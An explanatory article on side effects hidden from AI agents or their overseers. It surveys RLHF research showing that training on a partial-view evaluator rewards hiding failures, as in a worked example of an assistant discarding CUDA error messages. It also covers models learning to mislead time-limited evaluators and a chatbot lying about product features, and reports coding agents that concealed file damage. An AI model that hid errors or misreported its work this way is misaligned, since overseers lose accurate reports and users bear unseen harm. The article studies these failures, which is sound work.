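# Side effects that neither an AI agent nor its human overseers can observe

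## When is a side effect invisible, and to whom?

In AI safety, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes in the world and that its task did not call for. An agent here is any system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a cleaning robot, a self-driving car or a program that edits code on someone's computer. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase in its path while carrying a box across a room. Many side effects are harmless, and safety is concerned with the ones people would mind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes several caused by machines already on sale. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida, for instance, ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around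 the house. For software agents, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding permissions among the side effects that an assistant should minimise.

A change counts as a side effect only if the agent caused it. Krakovna and colleagues determine this by comparison with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. Whatever would have happened under the baseline is not attributed to the agent. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase. If the agent never opens the door in the baseline, the broken vase is a side effect. But if the baseline starts once the door is already open, the vase would have broken anyway, so the agent has no reason to go back and shut the door.

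People often judge an agent's behaviour to teach it which side effects to avoid. The evaluator is the person or model whose judgements train the agent, and the overseers are everyone responsible for the agent, including evaluators. This teaching depends on somebody noticing the side effect or being able to work it out. In some ordinary situations the evaluator cannot do so, the agent cannot, or neither can.

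### Penalties, written and learned

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a very small example, in which an agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way, and the shorter route pushes it into a position from which the agent cannot move it back. A second score, which the agent never receives, includes a side-effect penalty of 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues tested two learning agents, which learned to do well on the visible score but did badly on the hidden one. They expected this, since the visible score took no account of where the box ended up.

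The designers of that grid could write the penalty down because they had put the box there. Krakovna and colleagues point out that outside toy worlds, patching the reward by hand is tedious and misses every side effect the designer did not foresee or observe. They propose a general-purpose penalty instead. The agent earns extra reward for leaving future tasks possible, so it loses some of that reward if it breaks a vase, because no later task can put flowers in it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such methods rely on the agent's own description of its surroundings containing enough information to calculate what has changed.

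A learned penalty is a penalty for side effects that a system infers from people's judgements. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects, gathers feedback on its actions, turns the feedback into a penalty, and then replans with a fixed limit on how much worse it may do its main task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports success with several formats of feedback, though only in four simulated domains. People can also teach an agent that some actions are forbidden. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that blocking an action can work better than penalising it, because an agent may make up for a penalty with larger rewards later. But blocking places an extra burden on people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. People whose judgements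 are used to learn a penalty need the same understanding.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is widely used to learn people's preferences, including those about side effects. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their procedure has three parts that run at the same time.

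1. The agent acts, and a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they cannot compare them, in which case the software leaves the pair out.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up, and the clip that the person preferred should come out with the higher total.
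3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions, so that the total predicted by the reward model goes up.

The method is attractive because it saves human effort. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest.

The second part needs an assumption about how a person's values turn into choices. Write G for the return, the total reward of a whole sequence of states. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the rule to many kinds of human feedback. For a comparison between two runs A and B it reads:

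P(A over B) = e^(βG(A)) / (e^(βG(A)) + e^(βG(B)))

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^(βG(A)) gives the form in which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it:

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The positive number β measures how consistently the person picks the run with the higher return. With β = 1, the person is equally likely to pick either of two runs with equal returns, but picks a run that leads by 1 point about 73% of the time and one that leads by 3 points about 95% of the time. With β close to zero, the person chooses almost at random. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate a player's chance of beating another from the gap between their ratings.

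Training the reward model uses this rule to infer returns from choices. The rule converts the model's estimated returns into predicted choices, and the loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model gave 73% to the run that the person picked, the loss is 0.31. Had the person picked the other run, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have changed the model's estimates more. Only differences in return enter the formula, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level. Adding 100 to every return would leave every choice unchanged, but this does no harm because the best policy also stays the same. Lang and colleagues restate the result that, with unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who sees everything and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, the data determine the return up to an added constant.

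*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the rule from a short set of axioms, one of which is that adding an irrelevant option does not change the relative appeal of the others. This derivation makes the rule a defensible design choice, but it is not evidence that people follow it. Lang and colleagues say this assumption is false in practice. They keep it because it is optimistic, and they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model. Christiano and colleagues had earlier modified the rule to allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

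*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same sequence for language models. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to preference data, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. The book treats this sequence as one part of a larger training process, another part of which rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. Automatic checks can also miss side effects, because a program can confirm that code passes its tests without recording which files the agent deleted along the way.

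The formula with G describes someone who knows the whole run. Lang and colleagues replace this person with one who sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the returns expected under that belief. They show that training on such judgements can produce an agent that looks better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or one that gives up actual return to look good, which they call overjustification.

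### Who observes the consequence

Lang and colleagues model an agent that sees the full state of the world and an evaluator that has a restricted view. This is one of four possible arrangements.

| | Evaluator observes the consequence | Evaluator does not observe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent observes it** | A robot scratches a wall, registers the mark, and its owner is standing there | An installation fails, and the software assistant that received the error message keeps it off the user's screen |
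| **Agent does not observe it** | A robot vacuum cleaner spreads animal mess through the house, and the owner comes home to it | A coding agent runs a routine build command, and a script inside a downloaded package reads the user's login key |

The bottom right cell is the least studied in theory, but such cases do occur in practice. The login key example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on their users' computers. In the example, the agent asks for permission to build a project, and the user approves the harmless-looking command. The build runs a malicious script, and afterwards neither the user nor the agent knows what happened. In one of the reports, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

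Zhong and colleagues also found that, in 68% of the cases where a report showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong. Where reports recorded the user's awareness, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. These figures probably overstate how often users notice, because a public report exists only if somebody found the harm, and the cases in which the user never noticed came from security researchers who had gone looking. The true share of unnoticed harm could be a good deal higher, but a sample of this kind gives no way to estimate how much higher.

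Changes in working habits are also moving cases into the right-hand column. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how people used to follow an assistant turn by turn but now hand over tasks that run in the background, which gives them fewer chances to observe anything. An agent that misunderstands the situation can then carry its error into later steps.

### Four ways of not seeing

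"Does not observe" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

A fact that a party does not observe is a latent variable for that party, but the party can often infer it from what it does observe. A crash from the next room, for example, is good evidence that the vase broke. In the installation example of Lang and colleagues, the user sees a screen with no error message. Either the assistant left the system untouched, or it tried the installation, failed and hid the message. The user may well guess wrong, but the clean screen is still evidence, and someone who knew how often assistants hide errors would guess better.

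Some side effects can't be observed when they happen but can be found later or with a different tool. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building, which stays intact until it lands. Similarly, a user may not notice that code was deleted until something needs it. Zhong and colleagues built such a tool for coding agents, a filesystem that shows the agent which files each command has touched and lets it undo the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using this filesystem detected and reversed the damage in 8.

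People and agents can also have information and not use it. Lang and colleagues imagine a user who has logs thousands of lines long but will not read them. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that an agent's internal description of the world may include only what its assigned task requires. In their example, a self-driving car speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians. Its cameras may well record both the puddle and the pedestrian, but its planner has variables for travel time and collisions and none for wet clothes. The splash is then a missing feature, meaning that the agent has no internal representation of it, and a better camera would not change that.

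Some consequences are never measured. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise the possibility that recommender systems affect people's health or cognitive ability over time. If a system made its users slightly worse at concentrating, and nobody tested them before and after, no analysis could recover the effect, because the data would not exist. Such an effect differs from one discovered late only in that nobody measures it.

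An agent can also observe a change without knowing that people mind it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the robot that scratched the wall may detect the scratch but not know that it is undesirable. The same problem arose in the experiment with the new filesystem. In the 3 tasks where the agents did not reverse the damage, they thought the changes were part of the job, and the user had to reject the changes before they became permanent. Conversely, an evaluator sometimes never observes a consequence that they would mind very much.

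### The solvent and the drain

In an invented example of the bottom right cell of the table, a cleaning machine can use solvent or soap. The task value is 10 with solvent and 7 with soap. But solvent leaks into the drain in 20% of runs, and each leak subtracts 40. Neither the machine's sensors nor any camera available to the evaluator can detect a leak. The true value of solvent therefore averages 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, which is less than soap's 7, so soap is the right choice. The overseers' options depend on whether another instrument, such as a probe in the drain, could detect a leak, which the example leaves open.

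## What does feedback teach when only the evaluator cannot see?

In the solvent example, nobody observes the leak. Lang and colleagues analyze an easier case, in which the agent sees the full state of the world but the evaluator sees only part of it. Ordinary RLHF can still go wrong here, because it rewards the agent according to what the evaluator believes happened.

### The evaluator's estimate becomes the target

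Write s for a run, the whole sequence of states, and G(s) for its return, as before. The true value of a policy π is its average return:

J(π) = the average of G(s) over the runs that π produces

The evaluator never sees s. Each state produces an observation, such as a line in a log or an image from a camera, and the evaluator sees only the sequence of observations, written O(s). Different runs can produce the same sequence. The evaluator still cares about the true return and has to estimate it. The belief B(s′ | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to run s′ after seeing observations o, and the observation return is the return they expect under that belief:

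G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), with the sum running over every possible run s′

J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the runs that π produces. It measures how good the policy looks to this evaluator, while J measures how good the policy is. The evaluator compares two runs using the Boltzmann rule, with G_obs in place of G. The evaluator's belief can come from careful reasoning or from prejudice and need not be accurate, but its probabilities must add up to 1.

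The standard learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, which leads it in four steps to maximise J_obs.

1. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm knows the probability P that the evaluator prefers run A to run B.
2. It assumes that P = σ(β(Ĝ(A) − Ĝ(B))), where Ĝ is the return it wants to infer. Undoing the sigmoid gives Ĝ(A) − Ĝ(B) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)).
3. The evaluator's choices actually followed G_obs, so the right-hand side equals G_obs(A) − G_obs(B).
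4. Holding B fixed as a reference run and letting A vary gives Ĝ(A) = G_obs(A) plus a constant.

As under full observation, the constant is harmless, so the reinforcement learning step maximises J_obs. More data would not help, because the algorithm has already recovered the quantity on which the choices are based. The same happens with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A learner given B could sometimes do better, but Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about the true return can remain even then.

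Two runs with the same observations always receive the same G_obs, even if only one has a side effect. Suppose one run contains damage worth −6 and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of damage in each. The learned return then subtracts 3 from both. The agent learns a penalty for anything that makes the evaluator suspect damage, and the penalty applies whether or not the agent did the damage.

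### Two kinds of error and a theorem

An evaluator with an incomplete view can rate a run too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define an error for each case:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging the evaluator's overestimation and underestimation over a policy's runs gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), respectively. A policy misleads the evaluator if it raises either average and informs them if it lowers either. Training on J_obs favours more overestimation and less underestimation, since both make the agent look better.

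Lang and colleagues define each failure by comparison with a reference policy, and they use the truly best policy as the reference. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both Ē⁺ and J_obs are higher than under the reference, and overjustification if both Ē⁻ and J are lower. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates both with housework from his childhood. A child who wants to go out and play may sweep the dirt under the sofa so that the house looks cleaner than it is. Another may carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work. The second child really is cleaning, but takes longer and blocks the parents' view of the television.

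The theorem concerns a policy π_obs that maximises J_obs but not J, and a policy π* that maximises J but not J_obs. If each state produces a fixed observation, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single run. At most one of the two errors can be above zero, so G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) in every case. Averaging over the runs of any policy gives

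J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the left-hand side is larger for π_obs. The right-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The condition that π* does not maximise J_obs rules out ties. If the best policy, π*, had the same J_obs as π_obs, training might still settle on π_obs, but deceptive inflation requires π_obs to have a strictly higher J_obs.

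This algebra does not depend on RLHF, only on having two policies, one of which looks better than the other but is worse. Emmons told Filan that he expected the trade-off to appear in any process that maximises a person's belief about how good things are, and Filan added that people who pick whatever looks best to them could also run into it. The algebra also answers a question Filan raised about other reference policies. The result holds for any reference policy that is better than the trained policy but looks worse, and it can fail for others. For instance, a trained agent that both is and looks better than a do-nothing policy may show neither failure relative to that policy.

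The theorem does not show how large the loss will be. An overseer also cannot detect a failure just by finding that an agent looks better than it is. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the truly best policy has a positive overestimation error, and another in which a policy is better than it looks but still not the best available. The definitions require a comparison with the best policy, which overseers of real systems rarely have.

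### Hiding a failed installation

Suppose that in the installation example from the previous section, installing graphics drivers is worth 1 point. The assistant may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on a graphics card. This succeeds with probability p and is worth another 10 points. Failure subtracts 5 points. Emmons suggested that a failed attempt might break something else on the computer, in which case the loss would be a side effect in the ordinary sense.

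The assistant can make the attempt openly, or hide any failure by adding a short instruction that discards error messages. If the attempt succeeds, the log contains a success message either way. If it fails, an open attempt leaves an error in the log, while a hidden one leaves nothing about CUDA, just as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, which is represented by an extra penalty r.

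So a log with no mention of CUDA has two possible histories. Either the assistant stopped, for a return of 1, or it failed and hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Write h for the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The log then looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

With r = 1, the three sensible policies compare as follows. (The remaining policies skip the drivers, and none of them is ever the best choice by either measure.)

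| After installing the drivers | J when p = 0.5 | J_obs when p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | J when p = 0.1 | J_obs when p = 0.1, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, p = 0.5 and h = 0.5. An open attempt returns 11 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5. The evaluator can see what happened either way, so J_obs is also 3.5. A hidden attempt returns 11 or −5, an average of 3.0. But its failures produce the ambiguous log, which the evaluator values at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 instead of −5, so J_obs is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Because this is higher than the 3.5 for an open attempt, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them is deceptive inflation, since it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5.

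Open and hidden attempts differ only when the installation fails. An open failure looks worth −4, and a hidden one looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding wins whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which rearranges to

h < 5 / (5 + r)

The threshold does not depend on the chance of success, provided failure is possible. With r = 1 it is 5/6, so an evaluator who thinks 80% of ambiguous logs conceal a failure will still train the assistant to conceal failures. A stronger dislike of hiding lowers the threshold, but that dislike affects the feedback only to the extent that the evaluator suspects hiding. If the evaluator sets r at 45 and has a suspicion of 5%, hiding has a true value of 5.5 − 24.5 = −19. The evaluator, however, values the ambiguous log at 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5, and so gives hiding a score of 4.75, higher than the open attempt's 3.5. Evaluators who trust the agent can therefore train it into rare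 behaviour that they would consider a disaster.

### When suspicion is the problem

More suspicion would solve the problem in that example, but it can cause the opposite one. In the right-hand half of the table, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. However, the evaluator's suspicion is 90%, so stopping looks worth 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 and looks it, so training selects the attempt. The assistant tries an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the evaluator than a log that might conceal one. This is overjustification, since the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true return falls by 3.5.

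Lowering the suspicion below 5/6 does not solve the problem, because the assistant then learns to hide errors. Hiding always looks better than stopping, by p(10 + h(5 + r)), because a failed hidden attempt produces the same log as stopping and a successful one produces a welcome success message. Lang and colleagues conclude that, for any p strictly between 0 and 1/3, no level of suspicion leads standard training to the right policy.

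In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so an empty log can mean either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it. A verbose setting confirms success but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, which carries a penalty of r. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the best policy is to install NumPy with the default setting. If the evaluator thinks an empty log means success less than 30% of the time, training selects the verbose setting, which is overjustification. Above 30%, training selects skipping NumPy, because the assistant gets credit for an installation it never tried. This is deceptive inflation by omission, even though the assistant suppresses no messages.

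Filan questioned whether overjustification is a problem at all, since someone worried about an agent's mistakes might be glad that it takes trouble to keep them informed. Emmons agreed that he would not call it a new danger. He described it as a trade-off between information and performance, both of which people want, and said the lost performance could be seen as a tax on caution. He also found it somewhat hopeful that the same training process that rewards hiding failures also rewards drawing attention to real successes. This helps less with side effects, because the agent is rewarded for informing the evaluator only when the facts raise the evaluator's opinion of it. An agent that has broken something gains nothing under J_obs by reporting it, unless the evaluator already suspects something worse.

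### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument that training maximises J_obs requires each state to produce a fixed observation. The observation can be ambiguous, as the log is, but it can't vary at random. Suppose a faulty camera makes run A look 4 points better than run B half the time and equal to it the other half. With β = 1, the evaluator picks A with probability 98% in the first case and 50% in the second, or about 74% overall. Inverting the sigmoid at 74% gives a lead of about 1.05, although the average apparent lead is 2. The algorithm therefore learns something other than G_obs when observations are random. The relation between J_obs, J and the two errors still holds, but training is no longer guaranteed to find a policy that maximises J_obs.

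The derivation also lets the algorithm assign any return to any run. Many reward models, including the one Christiano and colleagues used, are restricted to adding up a score for each moment. Lang and colleagues tested the restricted kind in simulation. They gave a reward model one adjustable number per state, trained it on a synthetic evaluator's choice probabilities, and calculated the best policy for the learned rewards. In the CUDA example, the policy changed from hiding to open attempts exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the prediction failed in four settings, where the agent chose verbose logging instead of skipping the installation. The restriction probably explains these exceptions, since per-state scores can reproduce G_obs exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy one. Emmons suggested that inferring rewards for states can occasionally help, because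 the learner might work out that the evaluator liked the underlying result and then produce it without the display.

Boltzmann choice is an unrealistic but optimistic assumption (see the previous section), and it may be the least important one. Filan pointed out that it allows an algorithm to read the exact strength of a preference from how often the evaluator makes mistakes. Lang and colleagues also ask whether evaluators could avoid the problem by choosing in some other way, and give an example in which they can't. An agent has three options, a, b and c, of which the evaluator would like c best. The results of b and c look identical, except that c occasionally ends in the result of a, which looks different. Whatever rule the evaluator follows, the results of b and c must receive the same learned reward, so the agent never has a reason to prefer c. It picks b if that reward is higher than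 a's, because b produces the favoured appearance every time, and it picks a if the reward is lower.

The model also assumes the evaluator forms a belief about entire histories of the world, but Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people form beliefs about at most a few features of a complex situation. This is a serious obstacle to writing B down and correcting for it. It matters less for the theorem, whose proof would still work if G_obs were any rating based only on what the evaluator saw. Without a belief behind the rating, though, it would be harder to justify calling the overestimation error a false belief.

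The model is also optimistic because the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world and never directly on the agent's actions. This simplification means the agent cannot simply report its own results. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that their assets are growing. Software agents already write summaries of their own work, so an evaluator who relies on a summary is worse off than one who reads the log.

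### An evaluator who knows the policy

The examples depend on the evaluator not knowing which policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and how the world works, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence), then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy.

The reason is a basic property of Bayesian updating. An evaluator who knows the policy knows how likely each run is before seeing anything. Observations raise or lower those probabilities, but the average over all the observations the policy might produce equals the starting probabilities. The average of the evaluator's return estimates therefore equals the true average return. This holds even if the evaluator observes nothing, because they can calculate each policy's average return directly.

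In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, an evaluator who knows that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides errors will read a log without CUDA as certain failure and value it at −5. Hiding then scores 3.0, its true value. If the evaluator instead knows that the assistant always stops after the drivers, they will correctly value the same log at 1. The evaluator's suspicion is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, but in ordinary training it is the same for all policies, and the agent can exploit that.

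This result helps to interpret what Emmons told Filan in the interview. He said that perfectly accurate beliefs would remove the problem, but that a perfectly calibrated evaluator (one whose probabilities match how often things happen) could still fail when the agent works in a room without a camera. An evaluator who is right only on average about what agents do in that room will give the same rating to a careful run and a destructive one. Knowing the particular policy would let them rate the policy correctly, though they still couldn't tell its good runs from its bad ones. Lang and colleagues call full knowledge of the policy unrealistic, and it would be especially hard to obtain for a large neural network, because nobody can list what the network would do in every possible state.

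Evaluators might instead try to learn from experience how often agents hide things. Filan noted that this is circular, because expecting deception leads an agent to overjustify, while expecting honesty leads it to deceive. An accurate belief therefore has to match the behaviour it brings about. In the CUDA example with r = 1, a suspicion below 5/6 produces an assistant that always hides errors. Every ambiguous log then conceals a failure, so the suspicion is too low. A suspicion above 5/6 produces open attempts, so the ambiguous log never appears and the evaluator sees no evidence against the suspicion. This stable outcome is good when p = 0.5, because an open attempt is the best policy, but bad when p = 0.1, because the assistant keeps making attempts that it should not make.

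Emmons said that he and his co-authors had also considered an evaluator who chooses B strategically, interpreting observations in whatever way leads to the best trained agent. With p = 0.5, acting as if 90% of ambiguous logs hid a failure would work whatever the true proportion. With p = 0.1, no assumed percentage would work for every true proportion.

### Deception without intent

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive, using a definition by Peter Park and others under which deception is the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the other outcome. Neither quantity depends on what goes on inside the agent, so the label does not imply that the agent intends to fool anyone.

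Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately makes no claim that the agent has a model of the evaluator's mind or reasons about how to exploit it. An assistant may discard error messages by chance while exploring, receive better feedback, and do it more often as a result. Filan asked about a person who draws absurd conclusions, and they discussed a robot whose owner sees it open a refrigerator door and believes it has cleaned the house. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the behaviour results from training. Training would encourage the robot to open the door only if doing so earned extra approval. It would then be encouraging the behaviour because it caused the false belief, whether or not the robot understood why it worked.

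Because the definition leaves out intent, anyone who knows the policy, the evaluator's beliefs and the true rewards can calculate whether it applies. But this also makes the result depend on the evaluator as well as the agent. The same behaviour may be deceptive inflation with a trusting evaluator and not with a suspicious one. The result also depends on the reference policy. Emmons and his co-authors did not want an agent to count as deceptive merely because it failed to read out a telephone book and so left someone ignorant of the names in it. Measuring errors in return excludes facts that nobody cares about, and using the best policy as the reference avoids comparing the agent with one that only teaches. Filan noticed that if the best policy happens to keep people unusually well informed, an agent that informs them less may still count as deceptive for failing to match a standard it could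 not have learned. Emmons and his co-authors had considered letting readers choose their own reference policy, but decided that this gave too much freedom to change what the definition meant.

The theorem is therefore about incentives and does not establish that any system plans to deceive. Lang and colleagues distinguish their result from deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case of an AI system that pretends to share people's goals while preparing to take control. An unobserved side effect does the same damage and leaves the same clean log whether or not the agent intends to deceive, so the distinction matters little in practice until overseers look for a remedy. Questioning an agent about its plans could expose an intention to deceive, but an agent that learned by trial and error to discard error messages may have no such intention.

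## Has this been measured in trained models?

The results in the previous section describe idealised training, and Lang and colleagues tested them only on small simulated problems with a synthetic evaluator. The best-known example from actual training is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI described in 2017. The hand was being trained to grasp a ball, using people's comparisons of video clips filmed from one virtual camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Because this helped, the evaluators seem mainly to have lacked information. The agent probably received the ball's position directly from the simulator, which would put the case in the top right cell of the table in the first section, where the agent observes a consequence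 and the evaluator does not. But OpenAI offered the case as an illustration and gave no figures for how often it happened.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to measure how well people judge a language model before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model gets a question about a long passage, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through a freelancing website, could see the passage and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.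 Each task used 250 randomly chosen questions.

RLHF also needed a reward that imitated such evaluators. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

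| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators considered correct. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they considered correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance.

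The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full 3 minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

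These evaluators could see everything they needed, but they had only about 3 minutes to read passages that would take around 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The human results therefore belong in the left-hand column of the table, because they reflect a shortage of time or skill rather than a consequence the evaluators could not observe.

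During training, however, the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, and the language model received only about the first 480 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this by inspecting the code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They estimate that about 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. In most training examples, neither the model nor the system that scored it had enough information to determine the right answer. This puts the reading task, apparently by accident, in the bottom right cell during training. A model in that position can learn to argue convincingly even though it can't learn to be correct.

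Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the language model and the reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could take longer inputs, and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to over 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original run, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose, but this time it did not fall. Missing information explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it may not be enough to explain the rest of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is still unknown whether people would find the guessing model's arguments more convincing.

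Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many training systems shorten their inputs. Both points are reasonable, but a reader of the original paper would not have known about either restriction. The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that task, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it, but they doubted that the flaw accounted for most of the effect.

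### Feedback before and after the outcome

A cleaner test of missing information keeps the evaluator the same and changes only what they know. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by changing when the evaluator gives feedback.

In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products in an online shop. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product. The customer cannot see the features but needs a particular one, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers to pay less. The true utility of the conversation depends on what the customer does next:

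- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest price at which a suitable product was available, divided by the price the customer paid.

With ordinary immediate feedback, the customer judges the chatbot at the end of the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the customer first decides whether to buy, and a language model then simulates what happens, for instance that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution. Only then does the customer judge the chatbot. The two kinds of feedback average the utility over different beliefs:

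- Foresight value = the average utility over the situations that the evaluator considers likely after the conversation
- Hindsight value = the average utility over the situations that the simulator considers likely without having read the conversation

The foresight value works like the observation return from the previous section, except that the chatbot's own words are now part of what the evaluator observes. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims the cheapest one does, and the customer is 95% sure this is true. The purchase then looks worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. Feedback given in hindsight uses the true score of −1, so the honest answer scores higher. The simulator can make mistakes without recreating the problem, because nothing the chatbot says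 to the customer can influence those mistakes.

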